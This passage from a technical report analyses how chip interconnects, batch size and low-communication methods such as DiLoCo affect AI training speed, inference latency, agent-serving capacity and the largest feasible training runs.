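| 8 of 256 | 1.3× | 2.7× | About 2 months, or 8 with larger groups |

With 256 experts, group size matters more than bandwidth. Increasing the group size from 144 to 512 GPUs contributes a factor of about 2.1, compared with 1.3 from the extra bandwidth. With 32 experts, the larger group contributes a factor of only about 1.1, because each token goes to a single expert, which requires an eighth as many copies.

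The layout also favours the optical design. In all the simulated cases, the experts of one layer are spread over 32 sets of 16 GPUs, or 512 GPUs in total. An optical group holds exactly that many, while an electrical group has room for only nine of the 32 sets. The researchers used this layout for both networks, but a developer with electrical links would look for a better one.

Such a layout might exist. At 16 bytes per parameter, a common allowance for 16-bit training, one-eighth of this 4.7-trillion-parameter model spread across 128 GPUs would take up about 73 gigabytes on each, a quarter of a GB300's memory. A developer could then put two experts per layer on each GPU and keep all the expert traffic inside a group of 144 GPUs. This would need testing, because the chips also need memory for intermediate results and the new layout might slow down other parts of the step. If it worked, the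 optical network's advantage would fall from a factor of 2.7 towards the 1.3 that comes from bandwidth alone.

Because the paper is a vendor's simulation, it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact speed-up. The mechanism also has a limit. Bernadskiy and colleagues note that tests on Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE model showed diminishing returns beyond 256 experts. If developers stop adding experts, they will no longer need ever larger groups to hold them.

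### What measured comparisons can separate

MLPerf Training, run by the industry body MLCommons, is the best-known public test of training speed. Companies train the same models to the same quality and report how long it took. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* covers the November 2026 round, in which Nvidia entered a cluster of 10,240 GB300 GPUs in 160 racks. Google's largest entry had 8,192 of its TPU7x chips, and no entry used more than 128 AMD chips.

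We cannot tell from these results how much of the difference came from links. Companies chose which tests to enter, so Hardwareluxx could not compare the largest clusters. The only clean comparison of three chips used eight of each to adapt Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. Eight chips normally fit in one server, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about the network between racks.

In this round, software improvements raised Nvidia's results by 20 to 85 percent on unchanged hardware, depending on the model, and AMD's by about 20 percent. The top of Nvidia's range is larger than the 30 to 40 percent that Lightmatter's simulation attributes to bandwidth alone. But companies tune their MLPerf entries intensely for short, standard tests, so a real training run may gain less.

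A test of the effect of links alone would have to run the same chips and software in fast-link groups of different sizes. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) comes closer by benchmarking finished models on both B200 GPUs and GB300 racks, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But a GB300 rack has 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic speed and more memory than the earlier GB200 rack, so even a comparison within one generation mixes the effects of links and chips unless the testers choose matching versions.

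### Generating text one token at a time

Training can process every token of a text at once because the whole text already exists, but a model writing an answer must choose each token before it can start on the next. Epoch AI divides this work into two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results in memory. In the second, called decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, using the stored results at every step.

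Prefill resembles the forward pass of training, and bandwidth matters for the same reasons. Madhavan and colleagues simulated prefill for a mixture-of-experts model with 840 billion parameters. Their optical design had four times the bandwidth and groups of 1,152 GPUs instead of 72. The design cut the waiting time by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 on current GPUs, depending on prompt length, and by a factor of up to 5.7 on a future GPU.

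One of their cases used only 72 GPUs, so the larger group could not have helped, but throughput still rose from about 4,000 to 9,000 tokens per second per GPU. Quadrupling the bandwidth can produce such a gain only if communication takes at least 74 percent of the time on the electrical system, well above the highest share of 55 percent in the production training runs described earlier. Prefill with many users at once may spend that much of its time on communication, but only a measurement could confirm it.

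Decoding depends more on latency, because each token's message is only around ten kilobytes. In a model with 100 mixture-of-experts layers, a token makes at least 200 trips in sequence. Those trips add 0.02 to 0.05 milliseconds per token inside a fast-link group, where each takes 100 to 250 nanoseconds, and 0.4 to 2 milliseconds between groups, where each takes 2 to 10 microseconds.

More bandwidth or more chips cannot remove this delay, so it sets a minimum time per token. Real systems take longer because software adds its own delay to every exchange. For exchanges between groups, the minimum alone would limit a single answer to between 500 and 2,500 tokens per second.

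That floor matters more when the rest of the work takes less time. At 30 tokens per second, each token takes 33 milliseconds, and even the slowest links in this example account for only 6 percent of that. Most of the rest goes on arithmetic, software delays, and reading the model and the stored results from memory.

Developers can shorten the memory reads by spreading a model over more GPUs, but the benefit depends on how many GPUs the fast links connect. At 4 bits per parameter, the 840-billion-parameter model occupies 420 gigabytes. A GB300 rack reads memory at a combined 576 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole model in 0.73 milliseconds. A second rack would save another 0.36 milliseconds per token, but sending data over the slow links between the racks would add at least 0.4 milliseconds. Fast links between the racks would make the second rack worth using.

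Longer optical links add more delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel one metre through fibre, so 20 metres adds a tolerable 100 nanoseconds per trip. A one-kilometre link, which Lightmatter advertises as a benefit of optics, adds 5 microseconds. That delay could make it a poor choice for fast decoding, even if it connects distant racks with plenty of bandwidth.

Operators also have to decide how many users to serve at once. Serving more makes better use of each memory read but slows down every answer. Epoch AI notes that human reading speed was once the standard for a fast enough model, and that software agents have made it obsolete. An agent may generate thousands of tokens that nobody reads before its next action.

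### Reinforcement learning waits for the longest attempt

Generation speed affects training too, because developers now train models partly on their own attempts at problems. A simple loop of reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. The current model generates many attempts at a set of problems.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts.
3. The training chips update the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.
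4. They send the new parameters to the chips that generate text, and the loop starts again.

If the loop waits for all attempts to finish before each update, the longest one determines how long generation takes. If that attempt has 50,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens per second, generation takes 1,000 seconds. More chips can produce more attempts at the same time, but once each attempt has the memory and arithmetic it needs, they don't make the longest one finish sooner.

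Suppose also that scoring and updating take another 250 seconds. One loop then takes 1,250 seconds, of which generation is 80 percent, and 1,000 loops take 14.5 days. If twice as many chips halve the time for scoring and updating, the total falls to 13 days. Doubling the speed of generation instead cuts it to 8.7 days.

Faster links could provide only part of that doubling. At 50 tokens per second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, and the link delays in the earlier example make up at most a tenth of that. Larger fast-link groups could also speed up the memory reads if the developer uses more chips per attempt. Faster links do little to speed up the fourth step, because one GPU can receive the entire 420-gigabyte model in about four seconds at 100 gigabytes per second.

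Agents also spend time waiting for tools, and faster links can't shorten that wait. NVIDIA (2026) describes agents as mixing reasoning with tool calls and carrying a growing history from turn to turn. If running tests or loading web pages takes up half of the 1,000-second attempt, doubling the generation speed saves 250 seconds instead of 500.

Developers can also shorten the loop with asynchronous training, in which some chips keep generating attempts while others update the model. In the example, overlapping the two stages alone cuts the loop from 1,250 to 1,000 seconds, a 1.25-fold speed-up.

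A fully asynchronous loop goes further by starting a new attempt whenever an old one finishes. This helps most when attempts vary in length. If the average attempt takes 100 seconds and the longest takes 1,000, a system that gives each attempt its own slot leaves those slots empty, on average, for 90 percent of the generation stage. If enough completed attempts were always available, each step would take only as long as the 250-second update, and the loop would run five times as fast.

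The drawback of this speed-up is that a 1,000-second attempt would span four updates. Most of it would come from an older version of the model, so its result would be a less reliable guide to improving the current one. Developers can limit how old an attempt may be, but then they have to wait for some long attempts or throw them away. Fast generation is therefore more valuable to developers who can tolerate less delay between generating an attempt and using it to update the model.

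Asynchronous training is therefore an alternative to faster links. In this example, it can recover more of the idle time than any plausible reduction in link delay, and it needs no new hardware. Faster links can still increase the number of attempts each chip generates. The November 2026 round of MLPerf included a new test of this kind of training. The test used the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 and GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem.

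### Growth in capacity for agents

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combined this index with chip sales and found that total capacity for running agents grew much faster than 8-bit arithmetic capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

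The comparison is between all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of the finding, the 90 percent range for the growth in agent capacity is 4.2 to 5.1 times. The index is an estimate of how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

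Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 leaves a factor of about 1.8 that arithmetic speed does not explain. Faster links, larger and faster memories, and shorter number formats each account for some of it, but the analysis does not separate their contributions. Storing such a long text takes a lot of memory for every request, so memory may well account for more of the gain than links do.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including those in the NVL72 racks, supplied about 73 percent of the agent capacity but only 50 percent of the peak arithmetic. In Li's model, one GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, a chip from the previous generation. The group of chips joined by fast links also grew ninefold, from the H200's usual 8 to 72. This is consistent with larger groups helping, but almost everything else about the chip changed too.

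The next step looks smaller. In the model, Nvidia's coming VR200 has about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, and its NVL72 version still has 72 GPUs in a rack. Li also expects overall growth to slow, since chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Smaller gains would be expected if much of the earlier gain came from the one-time jump from 8 to 72 GPUs per group.

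The index estimates what hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If the index overestimates every chip by about the same proportion, the growth rate is unchanged. But newer chips often have less mature software, and if the index therefore overestimates them more, actual capacity grew by less than 4.6-fold.

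The difference between the generations is even larger on a measured benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays real sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run while keeping answers fast enough. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 NVL72 runs 57.5 agents per GPU on this test, about 41 times the H200's 1.4. Per megawatt of power, it runs about 24 times as many.

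The fixed speed requirement may explain why this ratio is so much higher than Li's factor of eight. A system that barely meets it can serve very few agents, so a moderate gain in speed can multiply the number. The benchmark compares complete systems with different chips, memory, links and software, so it does not show how many agents an H200 could serve if only its links were replaced with the GB300's.

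### Where optical links stand

Optical links already carry much of the traffic between racks. *PCCL* (2025), a paper on using optical circuits for machine learning, describes data centers that connect racks through optical switches but keep the fast links inside each rack electrical. Replacing those electrical links with optical ones is harder because they carry roughly ten times as much data per GPU.

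Huawei's CloudMatrix already joins up to 384 AI chips in one fast-link group with plug-in optical modules, but such modules use a lot of power. Bernadskiy and colleagues put their energy use at about 21 picojoules per bit, including the electronics on the chip that drive them. At 32 terabits per second, that would come to about 670 watts per GPU.

Co-packaged optics save energy by shortening the electrical path to the optical parts. Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate that an ordinary version uses 12 picojoules per bit, or about 380 watts per GPU. They estimate 4.3 picojoules, or about 140 watts, for Lightmatter's Passage, which stacks the chip directly on the optical layer. Passive copper needs about 5 picojoules, or 160 watts, so even on Lightmatter's own figures, Passage's main advantage over copper is that it can carry data farther.

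Few of these products have gone beyond early use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (August 2026), a survey of chip designs, still listed Passage as an early product. Lightmatter announced the M1000 version of Passage in 2025, with 114 terabits per second of total bandwidth. But a chip that meets its specification in a laboratory still has to work for years in a hot server rack. Harris described the company's current task as making reliable silicon in volume.

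Industry agreements may lower costs if they let buyers combine parts from different suppliers. The Optical Compute Interconnect agreement of March 2026 is part of this effort, but the links still have to be installed. Buyers also have to pay for lasers, fibre and testing every part before it is packaged with an expensive GPU.

Reliability may be a harder problem than cost. Lasers are sensitive to temperature and fail more often than copper connections, and a speck of dust can spoil a fibre joint. Lightmatter keeps its lasers outside the package so technicians can replace them without discarding the GPU. Its chips can also redirect traffic around a failed connection.

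With so many connections, even rare failures matter. In Lightmatter's simulated cluster, each GPU would need 80 optical ports of 400 gigabits per second, or 2.6 million ports on the GPUs alone. If one port in a million failed each day, the cluster would have two or three failures daily. Without spare connections to keep the run going, each failure could stop it. If each restart took about an hour, as Beam's typically did, the cluster would lose about a tenth of its time.

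## How large a training run can grow before communication stops it

Even a network that never failed would limit the size of training runs. A larger run needs more chips, so each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data with other chips, and eventually the exchanges take longer than the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this and found two limits. The first is the efficient-scaling limit, past which utilization falls sharply, so each further increase in compute takes disproportionately more chips. The second is the latency wall, past which no number of chips can finish the run in time.

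### The model's assumptions

In the model, a developer has three months for each run and trains on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so doubling the parameters quadruples the training compute.

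The simulated hardware is Nvidia V100, A100 or H100 GPUs in servers of eight, with slower links between servers than within them. The simulated language model is a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each, because matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a real model. For each size of run, a program searches the possible ways of dividing the work among the GPUs and picks the fastest.

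Most of the simplifications make the results optimistic. The analysis assumes that GPUs never fail, that every expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives the same number of tokens, and that most transfers overlap with arithmetic, so a real cluster would probably reach the limits with smaller runs. The assumptions about batch size and the number of layers could be wrong in either direction, and the evidence for them is thin.

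### The latency wall

A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. If each step covers B tokens, the run takes 20N/B steps, one after another. In a run of length t, each step can therefore last at most t × B/(20N).

Each step also has a minimum length. The forward pass goes through two multiplications per layer in sequence, and so does the backward pass. Tensor parallelism adds an exchange after each multiplication. If a multiplication and its exchange take at least a certain time, called the latency here, a step takes at least 4 × layers × latency. The run can finish on time only if this minimum is no longer than the maximum:

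4 × layers × latency ≤ t × B / (20 × N)

Solving for N gives the largest model that a developer can train in time t:

**N ≤ (t × B) / (80 × layers × latency)**

Epoch AI works through an example of a three-month run (7.8 million seconds) with 4 million tokens per step, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. The formula gives about 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training a model of that size would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and nearly two billion steps of about 4 milliseconds each, compared with six seconds per step for Meta's Llama 3.

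Training compute grows with the square of N, so the compute limit varies with the inverse square of latency. Halving the latency doubles the largest possible N and quadruples the compute limit, to about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP. Doubling the batch size or the length of the run, or halving the number of layers, would have the same effect.

Faster links can remove only part of the 9 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software, however small the matrices are. They allow about the same amount of time for the network. Even an instant link would therefore halve the latency and quadruple the limit at most. Further gains would have to come from the GPUs and their software.

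Present runs are nowhere near the wall, because a single multiplication usually takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than these delays.

Epoch AI made a separate estimate of the wall in a study of what could limit AI scaling by 2030. It assumes a training run of up to nine months, 60 million tokens per step (GPT-4's rumoured batch size), and four multiplications per layer in each direction. If every exchange stays inside a server of eight GPUs, a multiplication and its exchange take about 14 microseconds, and the wall is near 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. If each exchange spans 16 servers, the time rises to about 50 microseconds and the wall drops to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

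With other uncertainties included, the study puts the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It suggests larger servers as one remedy, which is the same idea as the larger groups of chips joined by fast links that optical links could allow.

### The efficient-scaling limit

Bandwidth causes trouble long before latency does. Chips lose efficiency when their pieces of work get too small. Suppose the smallest efficient piece multiplies a block of w × w parameters by k tokens. For a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how many chips can have a piece of at least this size:

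**chips = (B × N) / (4 × layers × w² × k)**

The numerator is the number of operations in one forward pass, counting a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. In each pass, a chip processes four times as many pieces of work as there are layers, because each layer has two matrix multiplications and the pipeline needs about twice as many small batches as layers to avoid idle time.

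The slowest links in an H100 cluster run between servers, so the researchers treat each server of eight GPUs as one large chip. For each server, w is about 26,400 and k is about 590. With 100 layers and 4 million tokens per step, training a model with 12.5 trillion parameters can keep about 300,000 servers busy, or 2.4 million GPUs. In three months at full speed, these GPUs perform about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is the amount needed to train the model.

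A model twice as large could keep twice as many GPUs busy, but training it takes four times as much compute. To finish on time, the developer would have to use even more GPUs and give each one a piece of the work too small to run efficiently.

The full simulation also accounts for latency and how batch size and layers change with model size. It sets the limit where utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. On H100s, that happens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts figure assumes each token goes to one expert per layer. Models that send each token to eight or more experts have more traffic, so their limit may be lower.

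The smallest efficient block gets larger as arithmetic speed rises relative to link bandwidth, because each exchange has to keep up with the arithmetic. The smallest efficient number of tokens depends in the same way on memory bandwidth. Combining the paper's equations shows how the limit depends on all three, as long as bandwidth is the only constraint and the chips keep the parameters in their main memory:

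**limit ∝ (link bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴**

Doubling only the link bandwidth would raise this limit 16-fold. Doubling only the arithmetic speed would lower it 16-fold, because faster chips need larger pieces of work to stay busy. This is why the H100's limit (2 × 10²⁸ FLOP) is slightly lower than the older A100's (3 × 10²⁸ FLOP). A company that buys faster chips without better links and memory can train its current models sooner, but will reach the limit with a smaller training run.

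Developers can still exceed the efficient-scaling limit if they are willing to pay for GPUs that are used less efficiently. When bandwidth is the constraint, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so doubling the GPUs would still make a run about 60 to 70 percent faster. When latency is the constraint, doubling the GPUs does not make the run any faster.

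The limit also depends heavily on how long the run lasts. In the chip-count calculation, it grows with the square of the time available, so a six-month run could efficiently reach about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but a one-month run only about 2 × 10²⁷. If Lockwood is right that developers now prefer shorter runs, communication could limit them at a much smaller scale than the headline figure.

### What better hardware would add

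Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100s with better links. "Fastest links everywhere" means any number of GPUs can communicate at the speed normally available only inside a server. The last column converts the gain for dense models into years of growth in training compute, using Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rate of 4.2-fold per year.

| Hardware | Limit, dense (FLOP) | Limit, mixture-of-experts (FLOP) | Gain, dense | Equivalent growth |
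|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ | – | – |
| Latency cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 5× | About 1 year |
| Fastest links everywhere | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 20× | About 2 years |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² | 2,500× | About 5½ years |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² | 4,500× | About 6 years |

Together, the two improvements raise the dense limit 2,500-fold, compared with 100-fold (5 × 20) if they worked independently. The gain is larger because each removes the obstacle that holds back the other. More bandwidth lets developers divide the work into smaller pieces, but fixed delays dominate when a piece takes only a few microseconds. Lower latency shortens those delays and makes such small pieces worthwhile, though developers still need more bandwidth to divide the work that finely.

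The 2,500-fold gain seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that better links might raise the limit at most 100-fold, but the 100-fold figure appears to come from an earlier calculation about latency alone. That calculation assumes bandwidth is already plentiful, so it starts from a limit of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which rises 100-fold when latency is cut tenfold. The table starts from ordinary H100 servers at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so it also includes the gain from bandwidth. The researchers call the combined case "perhaps unrealistically" optimistic.

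A gain of about 100-fold is nevertheless a reasonable estimate for links alone. The tenfold cut in latency includes the delays inside each GPU, which faster links cannot shorten. If using the fastest links everywhere raised the limit to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and instant links then halved the remaining latency, the limit would rise to at most 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 80 times the H100's limit, or about three years of growth.

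Existing hardware may already provide some of this gain. If the chip-count formula treats a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs as one large chip, the bandwidth limit comes to about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, based on the rack's memory bandwidth, its link speeds and a 16-bit peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each GPU. Latency would probably slow the run before it reached that size, as it does in the simulation with the fastest links everywhere.

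This is a rough extension of a 2024 model, and a new simulation would be more reliable. But it suggests that latency may limit the largest runs on current racks sooner than bandwidth does. More bandwidth could still speed up smaller runs, especially for mixture-of-experts models, without raising the maximum size much.

### How large a batch can be

Batch size influences these limits as much as the hardware does. A larger batch gives developers more work to divide among chips in each step and reduces the number of steps. But a gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, so enlarging an already very large batch hardly improves it, just as an opinion poll gains much more from going from 1,000 people to 2,000 than from 1 million to 2 million.

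In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish and colleagues described this trade-off with a simple curve. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write it in terms of the number of tokens needed to reach a given level of performance:

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At a tenth of the critical batch size, training needs 10 percent more tokens than the minimum. At the critical size, it needs twice the minimum number of both tokens and steps. At four times the critical size, it needs five times the minimum number of tokens and 1.25 times the minimum number of steps. Quadrupling the batch from the critical size therefore multiplies the compute by 2.5 but reduces the number of steps by only 37.5 percent.

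The critical batch size grows as training runs get larger, and the limits on run size depend heavily on how fast it grows. McCandlish and colleagues found that models with lower error could use larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from this that the critical batch size should grow with roughly the sixth root of training compute, and they used that as their baseline assumption. They also tried a rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which the batch size grows with about the cube root of compute.

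Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* that critical batch size grows with nearly the square root of the number of training tokens. If developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, it grows with close to the fourth root of compute. The table shows the batch size that each rule predicts for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the resulting efficient-scaling limit for H100s if the rule holds.

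| Rule | Growth with compute, C | Batch at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Efficient-scaling limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | C^0.17 | 27 million tokens | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | C^0.24 | About 100 million | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| DeepSeek | C^0.33 | About 530 million | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Small differences in the exponent matter because they compound. A larger batch makes a larger run possible, and the larger run can then use a still larger batch. Replacing the baseline batch-size rule with Zhang and colleagues' rule raises the limit 150-fold, a larger increase than using fast links everywhere provides.

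Their evidence comes from small models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the point where training takes 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would predict. It hardly changed when they made the model larger but kept the amount of text the same, and it grew when they trained a 302-million-parameter model on more text. This suggests that the amount of data determines how large a batch can usefully be.

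Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras later confirmed this with hundreds of models, another dataset and different training settings. They measured an exponent of about 0.46 for the amount of data, compared with 0.47 in the earlier study. This close agreement between two teams working under different conditions is good evidence for the middle row of the table, at least at small scale.

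The same study weakens the case for using DeepSeek's rule to estimate this limit. The rule predicts the batch size that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data, not the critical batch size. At current model sizes, its predictions generally fall between the two. But because the rule depends on compute instead of data, it may be badly wrong for much larger runs. The limit of 3 × 10³³ FLOP is therefore the least supported of the three, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call it rather optimistic.

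Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 16 million tokens per step, which provides a rough check on all three rules. For a run of that size, the baseline predicts a batch of about 9 million tokens, the rule of Zhang and colleagues about 29 million and DeepSeek's about 70 million. Meta's choice suggests that the baseline is somewhat low, although it doesn't show where the critical point was. Using 16 million tokens instead of 4 million in Epoch AI's example would raise the latency wall from 2 × 10³¹ to about 3 × 10³² FLOP.

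Developers can use larger batches on average by increasing the batch size during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters as training progressed. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew. The model ended up slightly better than the original version with 43 percent fewer training steps.

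If a developer could save the same share of steps at the latency wall, the largest possible model would have 1.75 times as many parameters and use about three times as much compute. The saving could be smaller because the original run may have used unnecessarily small batches. A frontier developer that already increases its batch size during training would save less.

A different optimizer, the method that turns gradients into parameter updates, might also allow larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested one that keeps parameters at a fixed overall size, training a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best achievable error stayed almost the same across that range, so the critical size was above 2 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' rule predicts a critical size of about 1 million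 for that amount of data.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from one model size and one amount of data, so it can't show whether the advantage grows, shrinks or disappears in larger runs. The two studies also define the critical batch size differently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that optimizers that also measure the curvature of the error could allow much larger batches, but they doubt that such methods are practical at the frontier.

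Newer work has refined the formulas but hasn't tested them near frontier scale. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a law that covers both the best and the critical batch size, because the older curve wrongly implies that the smallest batch is always best. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the best batch size. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 10,000 times as many tokens as the largest experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so applying even the best-supported rule to it requires extrapolating very far beyond the data.

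The ratio of tokens to parameters also affects the minimum training time. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If a developer uses a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens, total compute stays the same. The extra data allows a batch about 1.9 times as large, but the run still needs about twice as many steps. Each step takes less time because the smaller model has fewer layers, so the minimum training time rises by about 40 percent.

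The number of layers is just as uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows slowly with model size, based on the models behind the Chinchilla law, but nobody had tested whether that growth was necessary. Zhang and colleagues found that making a model wider or deeper had the same effect on its critical batch size. A developer could therefore choose wider models with fewer layers and still use large batches, though such models might perform worse in other ways.

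### When runs could reach the limit

In 2024, Epoch AI expected frontier training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, which was about 400 times the largest known run at the time (about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). At four- to fivefold growth a year, that increase would take closer to four years.

A newer starting point gives a more useful estimate. As of September 2026, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, with a range of four- to sixfold. The dates below are calculated from these figures, assuming growth continues at the same rate, and are not published forecasts.

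| Limit | FLOP | Growth needed since Grok 4 | Date at fivefold growth | Range at sixfold to fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, baseline batches | 2 × 10²⁸ | 40× | Late 2027 | Mid-2027 to early 2028 |
| Fastest links everywhere, baseline batches | 4 × 10²⁹ | 800× | Late 2029 | 2029 to 2030 |
| H100 servers, batches from Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 10³⁰ | 6,000× | Late 2030 | 2030 to 2031 |
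| Latency wall in Epoch AI's example | 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000× | Early 2032 | 2031 to 2033 |

Developers have not published the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026, so the largest run today may have used much more than Grok 4's. If one used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, a run only ten times larger would reach the first limit. But total training compute can include reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. If Grok 4's total includes it, the part the limit applies to was smaller, and training runs would reach the limit later than estimated.

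A much larger run would be hard to do at one site in 2026 because of the size of existing data centers. Epoch AI says the largest known data center has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization of the 16-bit peak, it would provide about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a ninth of the first limit.

### Whether money or power runs out first

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that their results can also be good news for continued scaling. At the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. If developers can train efficiently up to that size, they may run out of money before communication stops them. Under the most generous assumptions about batch size, a run large enough to reach the latency wall would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

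The first limit, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is much more affordable and would cost at least $20 billion at the same rental price. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that a single training system will cost $140 billion in 2028, so cost would probably not keep developers from reaching that limit. Communication could therefore constrain training in practice between roughly 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP, if the baseline batch sizes are right and the hardware behaves like servers of eight H100s.

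Limits on electricity and chip production may stop growth within the same range. Epoch AI estimates in its study of scaling that these limits would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, ten times the efficient-scaling limit for H100s, and that power would likely run short first. The study includes the latency wall but not the gradual loss of utilization as runs approach it, so a run of that size on H100 servers would need more chips and power than Epoch AI assumes.

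With larger fast-link groups or the batch sizes that Zhang and colleagues predict, the efficient-scaling limit rises above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Available power would then limit the largest runs of 2030 before communication did. Raising the efficient-scaling limit further with better links would not make those runs possible sooner, but links that used less electricity might.

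## Training methods that need less communication

Developers can also reduce the load on the network by sending less data over it. The best-known attempt is Distributed Low-Communication (DiLoCo), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). It lets groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. If software changes like this keep chips busy on slow links, faster links would not bring more capable models much sooner, if at all.

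### How DiLoCo works

Each group has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training text. Training repeats four steps:

1. All groups start from the same parameters.
2. Each group trains in the ordinary way for H steps without contacting the others.
3. The groups work out how far each parameter has moved and average these changes.
4. An outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared parameters, and every group receives the result.

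Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after H steps it is 0.90 in one group and 0.94 in the other. The average change is −0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. The outer optimizer scales this average change and adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves faster. This method produced better models than plain averaging in the 2023 tests.

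The groups' copies of the model diverge during the H steps because each group trains on different text. DiLoCo is therefore not equivalent to ordinary training, which averages the gradients after every step, and only experiments can show whether the resulting model is as good.

Synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100) instead of every step cuts the average traffic between sites by a factor of 100. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B at two sites with 8,192 GPUs each. Each site would add up its own gradients and send the other site the total, which is 405 billion 2-byte numbers, or 810 gigabytes. In ordinary training the sites would do this every six seconds, so the link would need about 1,080 gigabits per second in each direction. With H = 100, the sites would exchange 810 gigabytes every ten minutes, an average of 10.8 gigabits per second.

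In the original method, however, the groups stop training during the exchange. On a link of 10.8 gigabits per second, they would train for ten minutes and then wait for ten. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addressed this in three ways: the groups exchange a few layers at a time, keep training during the transfer, and send the changes as 4-bit numbers. In the example, 4-bit numbers would cut the average rate to 2.7 gigabits per second, and the groups would hardly need to wait.

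### Results against ordinary training

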